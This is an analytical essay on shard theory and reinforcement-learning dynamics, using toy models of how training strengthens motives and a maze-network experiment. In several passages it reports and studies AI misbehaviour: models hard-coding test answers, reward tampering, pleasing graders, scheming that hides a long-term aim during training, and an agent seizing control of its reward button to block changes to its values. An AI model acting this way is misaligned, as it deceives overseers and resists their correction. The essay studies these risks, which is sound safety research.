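Turner gave a more concrete version in a reply to Anthis's *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (2022). He imagined an agent that starts on the left of a maze and has to reach an exit placed at random in the right half. He expected training to produce a set of components, including something like "going right", which would raise the scores of certain actions, rather than a search for the exit that runs in every context. The agent should then be able to generalise competently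 in more than one way, depending on where it is.

Two of the three assumptions, learning from scratch and reinforcement learning, hold by construction in a maze agent. The third, predictive learning, is less certain. The CoinRun agents had no separate training to predict what they would see, so there is less reason to expect them to have a rich world model or a planner. A language model does learn to predict text before reinforcement learning, but that text is full of people's goals, so some of the influences on the model's decisions may have nothing to do with any reward it received.

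The theory's claim about artificial agents is therefore narrower than the story about the baby. The claim is that training leaves behind several influences on behaviour, which are active in different contexts, and that their strength in a context depends on what earned reward in similar ones. This could be true of networks even if human values were largely innate. Evidence about people still matters to the theory's credibility because, as Pope told Filan, most of its successes so far are explanations of things we already knew about people.

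Shard theorists have also made bolder claims. *Shard Theory* (Bose, 2024) tests the theory against nine theses in which Lawrence Chan summarised it in 2022. Some of them describe an agent as made up of shards that respond to concepts in a world model and bid for plans. One of the bolder theses holds that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences but hardly at all on its architecture, and another that designers could reliably shape those values by choosing what to reward and when. An experiment that finds two context-dependent influences in a maze agent supports the basic picture, but it provides almost no evidence that designers could reliably shape an agent's values.

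Pope said in the interview that he doesn't expect future systems to pursue roughly the same thing in every context, because such systems would be useless. He mentioned a language model that developers had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment, until it steered every conversation towards a wedding party. When it couldn't find a way, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding. This is a strange example to support his prediction, because it shows that training can produce something close to one goal in all contexts. Developers then throw the result away, so the prediction seems to be partly about which systems people will keep.

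### Two shards in a corridor

The following example is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. An agent stands in a corridor with a red object d steps to its left and the end of the corridor far off to its right. It has two shards. One adds 6/d to the score for going left, so it has more effect when the red object is close. The other adds 2 to the score for going right, wherever the agent is. The policy turns the scores into probabilities in the standard way:

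P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(6/d − 2))

| Steps to the red object | Score for left | Score for right | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 98% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2 | 18% |

The agent usually goes for the red object when it is near and for the end of the corridor when it isn't. Three steps from the object, the two scores are equal, but one step to the left raises the chance of going left again to 73%, and one step to the right lowers it. If the pull of the red object instead grew with distance, the agent would tend to turn back whenever it got close, and it would spend a lot of time going back and forth. Reinforcement learning should remove this kind of incoherence.

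A single utility function can also describe this agent. A red object is worth 6 divided by the number of steps it takes to reach, and heading for the end of the corridor is worth 2. The agent chooses between them with the same formula, so at every distance it chooses each option with the same probability as before. It is normal for a single agent to like two things and prefer not to walk far.

We can't even tell from behaviour how many terms there are. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, 6/d − 2, so adding the same amount to both never changes the choice. We could therefore give going right a score of 0 and going left a score of 6/d − 2. These scores describe an agent with one taste, for red objects, which becomes an aversion when they are more than three steps away.

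Pope also told Filan that researchers can sometimes rewrite a neural network as a procedure that minimises a single quantity, called an energy function, and produces exactly the same outputs. The energy function is no easier to understand than the network's weights. Pope takes this as a reason to doubt that utility functions are a good way to talk about values. A defender of utility functions could fairly reply that a useful one has to be about outcomes in the world, which the energy function isn't. But the defender would then need a way to test whether an agent's choices depend only on outcomes.

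### Observations that could separate the accounts

Researchers could look for separate causes inside the network. Suppose they find activations that carry the red object's pull and halve them. If there are two shards, the score for left becomes 3/d, and the tie moves from three steps to one and a half. Choices in corridors with no red object stay the same. But if the network only ever computes the difference 6/d − 2, the researchers can't halve one pull without the other. Halving the whole difference leaves the tie at three steps and makes the agent less decisive on either side of it. Finding separate causes would show that more than one thing influences the agent's choices. It wouldn't show that these influences depend on context in the way shard theory predicts, because a single utility function could also have two terms that the network computes in different places.

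Irrelevant cues can be used to test that. If the agent found rewarded red objects mostly in corridors with blue walls during training, the red shard should be more active when the walls are blue, even in tests where wall colour doesn't affect which objects the agent can reach or how far away they are. If blue walls double the pull to 12/d, the tie moves from three steps to six. A utility function that depends only on outcomes cannot include wall colour. If wall colour and every other cue that turned out to matter were added, the function would just restate the policy. However, it is hard to find a cue that is truly irrelevant. After such training, blue walls are evidence that red objects are rewarded, so an agent with one goal might respond to them because of what it has learned about the world.

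A further test is whether old goals survive new training. In the example, write the pull of the red object as w·x, where w is a weight equal to 6 and x is 1/d, or 0 when there is no red object. The policy gradient changes w by an amount proportional to

(1 − P(left)) · x when the agent goes left, and −P(left) · x when it goes right.

Suppose the agent is then trained for a long time in corridors without red objects and rewarded for something else. Because x is always 0, w stays at 6. When a red object appears again, the pull is as strong as before. If the agent had room for only one goal and the new training had replaced it, the agent would ignore the object.

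In real networks, the same weights serve many purposes, so later training can damage a pull that isn't in use, and some training methods steadily shrink all the weights. If an old goal does persist through later training, that counts against the idea that a new goal replaces the old one outright, but it is also what we would expect from a single utility function that values both goals. The strongest evidence for shards would be pulls that researchers can weaken one at a time, that respond to cues with no bearing on the outcome, and that outlast the training that built them.

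### Objections from genetics

Critics of shard theory see the heritability of values as a problem for the assumption that the brain learns values from scratch, starting from a few crude rewards. Behaviour geneticists have long found that most differences between people, including differences in political and religious values, are partly heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with genetic differences. It averaged about 0.49 across 17,804 traits in twin studies up to the early 2010s, and the home in which people grew up usually made much less difference.

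Filan put a version of this to Pope, pointing out that twins who grow up in different families still resemble each other in many ways. Pope replied that he wasn't defending a blank slate, and that for any trait his starting guess would be half genes and half environment. He denies only that genes specify the behaviour directly. Genes can make sugar more rewarding for one person than for another, and the first person then learns to seek out ice cream. This is a reasonable answer, because heritability figures don't show how genes have their effect. For the same reason, the figures can't count in favour of shard theory.

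Pope acknowledged that religiosity is harder to explain. There is no obvious way for a reward for sugar or smiles to lead to regular prayer. He suggested that genes might be able to detect the overall pattern of brain activity that goes with awe, and reward it more in some people than in others. That may be right, but it makes the inborn part of the theory seem much less simple.

Another objection is that the heritability of some traits rises with age, when one might expect learning to dilute the influence of genes. The heritability of intelligence rises from around 20% in infancy to around 80% in adulthood. But this fits the theory too, because people with different inborn rewards could take years to find the occupations and company that suit them. Genes also affect the anatomy and wiring of the whole cortex, but Pope and Turner claim only that the cortex is locally random. Similarly, the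 networks that play CoinRun have a fixed layout designed for images, and they still have to learn what a monster is.

I think a more awkward case is a rat experiment that Pope himself described. Researchers sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, which the rats hated, so they learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a substance that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although they had only ever experienced the salt water as punishment. A theory in which past reward builds every preference predicts that they would have kept avoiding it.

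Pope's explanation draws on the neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes. Rats may have an inborn circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt, which in effect gives their genes a pointer to whatever represents "salt is here" in the rat's world model. When the body is short of salt, another inborn circuit would make that representation attractive. The explanation is plausible, but it adds a source of motivation that isn't a shard. Most artificial agents have nothing like it, so the case weakens the theory of human values more than the claim about networks.

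### Objections from attention and imitation

Bose argues that shard theory covers only one kind of human learning, which resembles the conditioning that teaches an animal to link a cue or an action with a reward. People also remember facts, imitate others from infancy, and adopt aims that someone has explained to them. Bose thinks most of the ideas behind our long-term plans come from other people rather than from rewards we have received ourselves.

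Attention also affects what we learn from an experience. Past reward can capture attention from the bottom up. In one experiment that Bose describes, people searched for circles of particular colours, and circles in colours that had earned them money caught their eye faster. People can also direct attention from the top down, as when a student decides to concentrate on a lecture. The peer-reviewed study *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* scanned people's brains as they learned a series of new rules. It found that a region at the front of the brain, which tracks how valuable things are for the current goal, helps to form abstract representations by controlling visual areas. In the juice story, predictive learning builds the concepts first and shards then use them. This result suggests that values also affect which concepts people form.

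Pope says that shards can act on thoughts as well as movements. A state of mind can be the context that activates a shard, which can then influence what the person thinks next. Filan, a vegan, mentioned that abstract principles affect what he orders from a menu. Pope suggested that people learn to prefer consistent beliefs, which can lead some to extend their moral concern to animals. On this view, shards that respond to more abstract contexts also produce conscious plans.

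This preserves the theory but makes it less informative, because if deliberate self-control, moral principle and sudden craving all count as shards, it is hard to think of a human motive that wouldn't. Imitation is a particular problem, since someone who copies a stranger's ambition has not been rewarded for that ambition before. Pope could trace the imitation to earlier rewards for copying people, but those rewards would explain very little about which ambition the person ends up with. The problem is more acute for language models, because most of their training consists of imitating text.

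### Whether the theory can fail

Nobody has given a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network. Turner accepted part of this criticism in his reply to Anthis. He thought that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake, and said that it wasn't yet ready to make precise predictions, though it did make informal ones such as the one about the maze. Udell wrote that shard theory would probably fail, as most new theories do. He also wrote that it couldn't explain why people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes. In shard theory, inborn reward circuits do that job, and they have no access to what a person has come to understand.

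Pope and Turner use a made-up phenomenon, anxiety around tall sunflowers, to show that their theory rules some things out. They look for past rewards or punishments connected with sunflowers that could explain the anxiety and find none, so the theory correctly predicts that people don't feel it. If most people did, that would count against the theory. Turner has made a similar point about obedience. People will follow cruel orders from a man in a lab coat because they have often had reason to defer to someone like him, but it would be hard for the theory to explain why they became just as obedient around chihuahuas.

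I find this only partly convincing. The example does show that the theory can't be used to explain absolutely anything. But Pope described it to Filan as a "retrodiction", an account of something already known, and such accounts are easy to construct for human lives. If the anxiety had been real, a determined shard theorist could have attributed it to childhood encounters with wasps, or to a fear of tall things learned from people looming over our cots. Nobody has a full record of the rewards in a person's life, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two contexts have to be.

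Researchers can test shard theory on artificial agents because they can log every reward and the situation in which it occurred. They can write down in advance where each influence should be strong or absent, then retrain the same network with a different history and check whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Like a fear of sunflowers in people, an agent's strong attraction to something would count against the theory if neither that thing nor anything similar had accompanied reward in training.

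## Why a trained agent might or might not pursue reward itself

Reward itself is present every time an agent is rewarded, so shard theory allows for an agent that seeks reward. The claim that a baby's juice-shard steers towards juice rather than reward therefore needs a separate argument. Turner gave a general one in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In the maze with a button that raises the recorded reward, a reward optimiser presses the button and ignores the door. The definition covers only the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network. Turner expected that reinforcement learning would not generally produce such agents.

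Turner also objected to treating reward as a measure of how good each outcome is. Designers often add small rewards for partial progress, for example, without valuing the progress for its own sake. He prefers to think of reward as a schedule for training useful patterns of computation into a network.

### What reward strengthens

In Turner's main example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" or "the evening will be fun". Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person mostly becomes keener on pizza and company. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought too. Turner regards this as the most direct route to a reward optimiser, with training reinforcing some decisions that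 the agent already makes for the sake of reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot eventually learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press it again. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want this, because its training so far has strengthened routines for finding and moving trash. He suggests saying "cognition-updater" instead of "reward", because the ordinary word makes the signal sound like something an agent must enjoy.

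Turner originally wrote that policy gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim, and now says only that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A very small policy, made up for illustration, shows the difference. Its score for going right is

w₁ · (door on the right) + w₂ · (wall is blue)

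where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. Suppose w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, so wall colour has no effect. With the door on the right and a blue wall, the agent goes right 73% of the time. If it does so and earns a reward of 1, the policy gradient raises both weights by the same amount, 0.27 times the learning rate. The wall now has some pull, although it had nothing to do with the choice.

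If the walls are blue whether the door is on the left or the right, rewards for going left will push w₂ back down. But the network might also compute "going right will earn reward". In training, this is true exactly when the door is on the right, so its weight rises as fast as the door's and isn't pushed back down. A network that represents reward could therefore come to act on it, even if it had never before made a decision in order to get reward. Turner's conclusion is more likely to hold for a maze agent that starts with random weights than for a network that already has a concept of reward.

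### The argument from selection

Turner argues that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it. This is his answer to the common objection that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, and so must produce agents that aim at reward. His example is evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including through relatives) but produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who rarely think about gene copies. He adds that this only shows that the objection's inference is invalid, and reinforcement learning might still produce reward optimisers for some other reason.

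More specifically, he argues that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the red door in the training mazes. Training therefore gives reward optimisers no advantage over agents that simply do the task.

This answer depends on reward matching the task throughout training. When a grader makes mistakes, the two no longer match, and an agent that looks for whatever the grader accepts will earn more reward than one that does the task faithfully, so training favours the first agent. Training could also favour a cruder habit that involves no thought of reward, such as writing code that recognises the test cases.

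Turner also argues that a capable agent that wants trash put away would leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that the trash would then stay on the floor. Turner thinks people avoid wireheading, or stimulating their own reward circuits directly, for the same reason. Pope adds that such an agent would probably still try to control the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. It would be seeking power rather than reward, but that would still be a problem for the button's owner.

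The argument works only if the agent acquires strong aims other than reward before it understands the reward button. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it has those aims.

Turner still expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker values concerning reward. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. That is close to the choice that defines a reward optimiser, but pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's training signal, and Turner says he doesn't know how the two are related.

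### Planners that search for reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free agent has no separate simulation of its environment in which to try out actions. The most direct objection to his title is that other methods search for reward by design.

Value iteration keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If a hugely rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value spreads back until the agent sets off to get it. Mathematicians have proved that methods like this find the best possible policy under certain conditions. Turner argues that those conditions don't hold for real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He also sets aside AIXI,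 a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, because he doesn't think any practical form of training approaches it.

It would be odd to deny that some practical planners pursue reward. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards in Atari games, then searches before each move for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total. It uses these predictions directly to choose its actions, even after training ends.

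But the plans it finds depend on how its predictions generalise. In the red-door mazes, the predictor could learn to expect reward from red things, and the agent would then pursue those. A planner that relied on the CoinRun critic would have headed for the wall, because the critic's values were highest just before the wall. Planning can therefore produce goal misgeneralisation as easily as a reward optimiser.

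The planner is more prone to pursuing reward itself in one respect, because it has no learned values concerning doors or trash that could compete with reward. If its predictor learns that pressing the button raises the recorded reward, the search will choose the button. Turner thinks his main lessons carry over to model-based methods, but that the set-up will substantially affect which values an agent develops. The distinction between model-based and model-free agents isn't always sharp, since the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan even though its network was trained without a model.

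### Reward optimisation and specification gaming

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by hard-coding the answers to a test. When people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong, he replied that they were using "reward hacking" to mean two different things. In reward optimisation, the system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value. In specification gaming, the system finds an unintended solution that earns reward. Turner thinks researchers have observed almost entirely specification gaming, and notes that a model hardly ever altered its own reward function in Anthropic's reward-tampering tests.

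A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward for its own sake. A model that writes that it should do something to get higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what people have written about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or want it for its own sake. Of these possibilities, Turner argued against only the last. His own claim is also hard to confirm, because a model that hard-codes the answers to a test could write the same code out of habit or because it wants reward.

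Turner's distinction is also hard to reconcile with the original 2022 definition. A model that hard-codes test answers gets reward without doing the task. If it would reliably choose this over a correct solution that the tests wrongly reject, it literally meets that definition. Turner can exclude it only by requiring that a reward optimiser also act on the reward signal itself.

Turner does admit one substantial mistake. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main aim, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward by then. This seems right for people, who value friends and food long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward are already available for training to strengthen. Turner did say in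 the original essay that he hadn't yet tried to analyse the effect of pretraining.

For this reason he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. He has two further reasons. Models may have picked up the stereotype that clever AI systems always chase reward, and may act on it because they see themselves as such systems. Giving language models priorities has also turned out to be easier than he expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to.

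Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. He says that to prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a credible result showing a system that, when it must choose between doing the task and getting a higher reward signal, chooses the signal more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

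A separate prediction concerns the cause. It would fail if the result above occurred and there were good evidence that the model wasn't just imitating stories about misaligned AI. A replication in a model that had read nothing about AI would be enough. So would a reliable demonstration that the behaviour persists when stereotypes about misaligned AI are removed, or a credible analysis tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

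These conditions make the predictions testable, but they cover less than many people worry about. A model could shape every answer to please its grader without interfering with the reward signal, and it isn't obvious that this would meet the conditions.

### How quickly a motive grows

The dispute so far is about which thoughts training strengthens, and the policy gradient gives an exact answer for a simple enough agent. Suppose an agent acts on motive 1 with probability p and otherwise on motive 0. Motive 1 has a score θ and motive 0 has a fixed score of 0, so

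p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

If the motives earn average rewards R₁ and R₀, the agent's average reward is

J = p·R₁ + (1 − p)·R₀

The policy gradient moves θ in the direction that raises J. Differentiating gives dJ/dp = R₁ − R₀ and dp/dθ = p(1 − p), and multiplying them gives the rate at which θ changes:

dθ/dt = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

Here t is the amount of training, scaled by the learning rate. The last factor is the difference in reward between the two motives. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent acts on each motive half the time, and close to 0 when one of them is rare. So training can't strengthen a motive the agent never acts on, and it doesn't change the balance between two motives that earn the same reward.

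A rare motive therefore takes a long time to spread, even if it earns much more. With a difference in reward of 1, solving the equation gives these times:

| Initial probability of motive 1 | Training needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for language models. The expected change in an answer's probability is proportional to its current probability multiplied by a term that works like fitness in biology. This term adds up the rewards for answers to many prompts, weighting each reward by how strongly training on the rewarded answer affects the original one. An answer can therefore become more likely because of rewards the model earned on other prompts.

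This carry-over is why a general motive might win. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that, with more than two options, the update to each option's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose an agent trains in several environments, and in each one it acts on a general motive, "find out what earns reward here and do it", 1% of the time. It follows a local habit, such as heading for doors, 10% of the time. The other 89% of the time, it does something else and earns nothing. Acting on either the motive or the habit always earns 1, so the average reward is 0.11 and each beats it by 0.89.

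The general motive has one score, which the agent uses in every environment, whereas each habit has its own. One pass through all the environments starts by changing the scores at these rates:

| Number of environments | Push on the general motive | Push on each local habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 50 | 0.445 | 0.089 |

With one environment, the habit's lead over the general motive grows. With 50, the general motive keeps gaining on every habit, even though it started out ten times rarer and never earns more reward. The break-even point is ten environments, or 100 if the general motive had started at 0.1%.

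The result assumes a single shared score. A network might instead learn to seek reward in mazes and, separately, to seek reward when writing poems. Each of these would gain from only one environment, so the advantage would disappear. The advantage is also not specific to reward, because "do what the instructions ask" would gain in the same way if it worked in every environment. Turner had already written in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once, but that wanting reward was only one of the values that could produce the rewarded behaviour.

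### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, turns this reasoning into a general way of predicting an AI's motives. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation within the AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate (quoted in Betley 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). The example given, a routine that grabs trash when trash appears near the centre of view, comes from Turner. The definition of a cognitive pattern is close to that of a subshard.

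According to the model, training selects a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected. For example, if coins earn reward, a pattern that makes an agent fetch coins helps to cause the updates that strengthen it. How common a pattern becomes also depends on how likely it was at the start, which can reflect pretraining or how easily the network learns the pattern.

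This resembles Bayesian reasoning, in which a prior belief combines with evidence, but only roughly for the two-option agent above. In Bayesian updating, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the same factor however unlikely the hypothesis was, whereas the factor p(1 − p) in the policy gradient means that a rare motive gains much less from the same difference in reward.

In this model, "motivation" has a behavioural sense, so an AI can have a motive without any separate part of its network corresponding to it. This makes the model easier to apply than shard theory, but it also means its correct predictions wouldn't show that shards exist.

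Redwood Research uses similar reasoning to compare reward-seeking with scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training only to serve a hidden long-term aim. Each involves one goal that applies in every context, so training could reinforce either in many environments. But a schemer also needs a rule telling it to stop seeking reward when doing so no longer serves its aim. The AI never uses that rule in training, so the rule may disappear, leaving an AI that simply seeks reward. This is plausible, though parts of a network that go unused in training can also persist, like the pull towards red objects in the corridor example.

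### Skill and variety

The calculation with local habits assumed that every motive already worked perfectly. *Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, lets the agent improve. It writes the expected reward in an environment as

p·s + (1 − p)·ℓ

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward. The reward-seeking skill, s, is the average reward when it does so, and the local skill, ℓ, is the average reward when it doesn't. Replacing R₁ and R₀ in the two-option formula with s and ℓ shows how p changes. Meanwhile, each skill improves at a speed that depends on how often the model uses it and on a quantity that the essay calls learnability.

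A "reward-seeker" in this essay is a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, for its own sake or as a means to something else, and acts on that reasoning. Such a model doesn't have to meet Turner's definition, because it could think about its grader on every task and still refuse to press the button.

In a single environment, local skill usually catches up before reasoning about reward becomes common. Suppose the model starts out reasoning about reward 1% of the time, with a fixed skill of 0.6 when it does, while its local skill starts at 0.3 and has a learnability of 1. (These numbers are added here for illustration.) The model practises local skill the other 99% of the time, so that skill reaches 0.6 after about 5 units of training. By then the model reasons about reward only about 1.01% of the time, and doing so no longer gives it an advantage.

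Now suppose the model trains in 1,000 such environments at once, and that reasoning about reward carries over completely between them while local skills don't carry over at all. The push on p is then 1,000 times stronger, but each local skill improves no faster than before. When reasoning about reward reaches 50%, local skill has risen only from 0.3 to about 0.32.

*Physics of RL* identifies two ways for reward-seeking to dominate in a single environment. It can start with higher skill and keep its lead for long enough, or start at equal skill and improve faster. The essay defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot.

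The essay then varies the environments, placing up to 10,000 of them at points in an abstract space so that training carries over more between neighbours. The overall pattern holds in three arrangements, as long as thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills do. Only the slopes of the lines are meaningful here, because the simulation rescales each arrangement to keep the numbers manageable.

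The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely therefore depends on substantial assumptions. The essay treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that skill gained by pursuing a task directly doesn't help a model that is also thinking about reward. It calls this last assumption probably quite unrealistic. A model that is good at programming would surely remain so while thinking about its grader, and allowing for this would make reward-seeking win more easily.

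One reader objected that training may not favour thinking about reward, because such thinking takes effort. If an agent still needs local skill to get anything done, developing that skill further may be more effective. The reader also observed that arithmetic carries over between many environments too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

Another commenter pointed out that the behavioral selection model had lacked learnability. In the older account, reward-seeking spreads because some forms of it already use the most effective strategies. In the newer one, a motive that starts out ineffective can still outcompete others because it improves quickly. Thinking about reward might help a model discover good strategies, but the commenter thought that narrower drives might do this better by directing attention to what matters in a given task.

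### Starting conditions

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect what it learns afterwards, proves that when two motives earn the same reward, the one the agent acts on more often keeps increasing its lead as long as some worse option remains. Suppose two motives both earn 1, and the agent acts on one 20% of the time and on the other 10%. The rest of the time it fails and earns 0. Each motive beats the average reward of 0.3 by 0.7, so the more common motive's score rises by 0.14 and the other's by only 0.07.

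The proof assumes that the training algorithm uses the exact average effect of every choice. Real training works from a limited number of attempts, so chance also affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations, agents that started out equally likely to choose either of two equally good options often came to favour one, depending on which they happened to try early on. The effect was stronger with small batches and large updates.

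Geodesic also simulates a simple case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent has an aligned motive and a misaligned motive that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have exactly the same success rate throughout training, so the training scores can't distinguish them. In new situations, only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaves well.

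A good start offers less protection when the motives earn different rewards. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating on all of them. If cheating starts out rare, the agent first learns to work honestly, but it eventually switches to cheating if training continues. Under the two-option formula, with a reward difference of 0.2, an agent that cheats 1% of the time and works honestly otherwise takes about 540 units of training to reach cheating on half of all attempts. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 5,000.

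These results are about equations, and Geodesic says they don't prove that the same effects occur in language models. It does cite experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues, who built language models with known mixtures of behaviour and found that reinforcement learning could change the mixtures in a similar way. But those mixtures were artificial, and nobody knows which motives a commercial model has when reinforcement learning begins.

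*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that designers should influence which motives a model tries out, because a reward function can evaluate only those. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that such interventions could have unintended effects. For example, designers might remove a model's general knowledge about graders to discourage it from pleasing them. Suppose the model has already learned to follow automated graders to the letter, mostly when it thinks one is present. If it can no longer recognise them, the habit may spread to work it does for people. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but uses it to show how little anyone can predict about these changes.

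### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Theories of this kind need numbers from real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait, or feature of a model's behaviour, more or less common. The researchers checked it across reinforcement learning pipelines and language models. If researchers can identify which pressure spreads an unwanted trait, developers could change that pressure, which should work better than suppressing the trait afterwards.

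The framework predicts that more varied training, with total computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. Computation is held fixed because adding environments would otherwise also mean more training. The example with 1,000 environments shows how variety alone could have this effect. If all 400 units of training take place in one environment, local skill catches up after about 5 units, and thinking about reward then becomes even rarer than at the start. If the 400 units are spread over 1,000 environments, each local skill gets very little practice, while thinking about reward is strengthened by training in all of them and passes 50%.

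Evidence from large models is still mixed. Later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 sided with their grader more than earlier ones did, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect.

### One general motive or many shards

All these models share shard theory's central mechanism, in which training strengthens influences on behaviour according to their results, and context determines which are active. Shard theorists expect a conflict between two shards to last if both continue to earn reward, and the models make this claim more precise. In the two-option formula, when R₁ equals R₀, the average update is zero and the agent keeps whatever mixture it has. Geodesic suggests that a model may have no single reason for an action, because several motives contributed to it and training strengthened them all.

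The disagreement is about what varied training does to this mixture. Udell expected a trained network to end up with many proxies for reward, each with some lasting influence. *Physics of RL* and Trait Selection Decomposition predict that one widely useful motive will replace the local ones if training is varied enough. The definition of a shard would let a shard theorist describe such a motive as a shard whose context is any task. But the agent would then behave much like one with a single goal, so the expectation of many competing influences would be wrong for that agent.

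Which of these happens depends largely on how much training in one setting affects behaviour in others. If a motive strengthened in mazes hardly affects how an agent writes code, the agent will keep separate habits for each setting, but if it carries over almost completely, the general motive has the advantage. The small networks in maze and platform games each trained on a single game, so there is little reason to expect them to have a general desire for reward. A language model that trains on thousands of kinds of task, and has read about graders beforehand, is much more likely to develop one.

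## A maze-solving network drawn to two places

Turner had predicted that a maze agent would learn several influences, each strong in some situations and weak in others. His team looked for these influences in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained for their research on goal misgeneralisation, and reported the results in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Of the experiments on small agents, this comes closest to a direct test of shard theory, because the researchers altered the network's internal activity as well as recording where the agent went.

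### The network and the fork in the maze

The network controls a mouse looking for cheese. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across its whole input, so each number it produces depends only on a small patch of that input. At every step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put). It has no memory of earlier steps.

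The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. During training, the cheese lay on a random free square in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. By the end of training, the mouse reliably reached the cheese.

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, whereas a mouse that just went to the top-right square of the maze would often have missed the cheese. This difference matters for shard theory because the mouse had to reach the right area and then find the cheese there. Langosco and colleagues also trained 14 sister networks with blocks of other sizes, from a single square up to 15 by 15. The network trained with a single square learned to go there and never went out of its way for cheese elsewhere.

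In testing, the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others, and in a few it settled somewhere else. To study the choice, Mini and colleagues used what they call the decision square, where the route from the start splits into one branch for the cheese and another for the corner. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square and can't be used to tell which the mouse prefers.

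### Predicting where the mouse will go

The researchers ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They excluded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the training block, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time.

They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements, to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese. They fitted the model on four-fifths of the mazes and tested it on the rest. Out of 11 candidate measurements they kept three: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to get the cheese.

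| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
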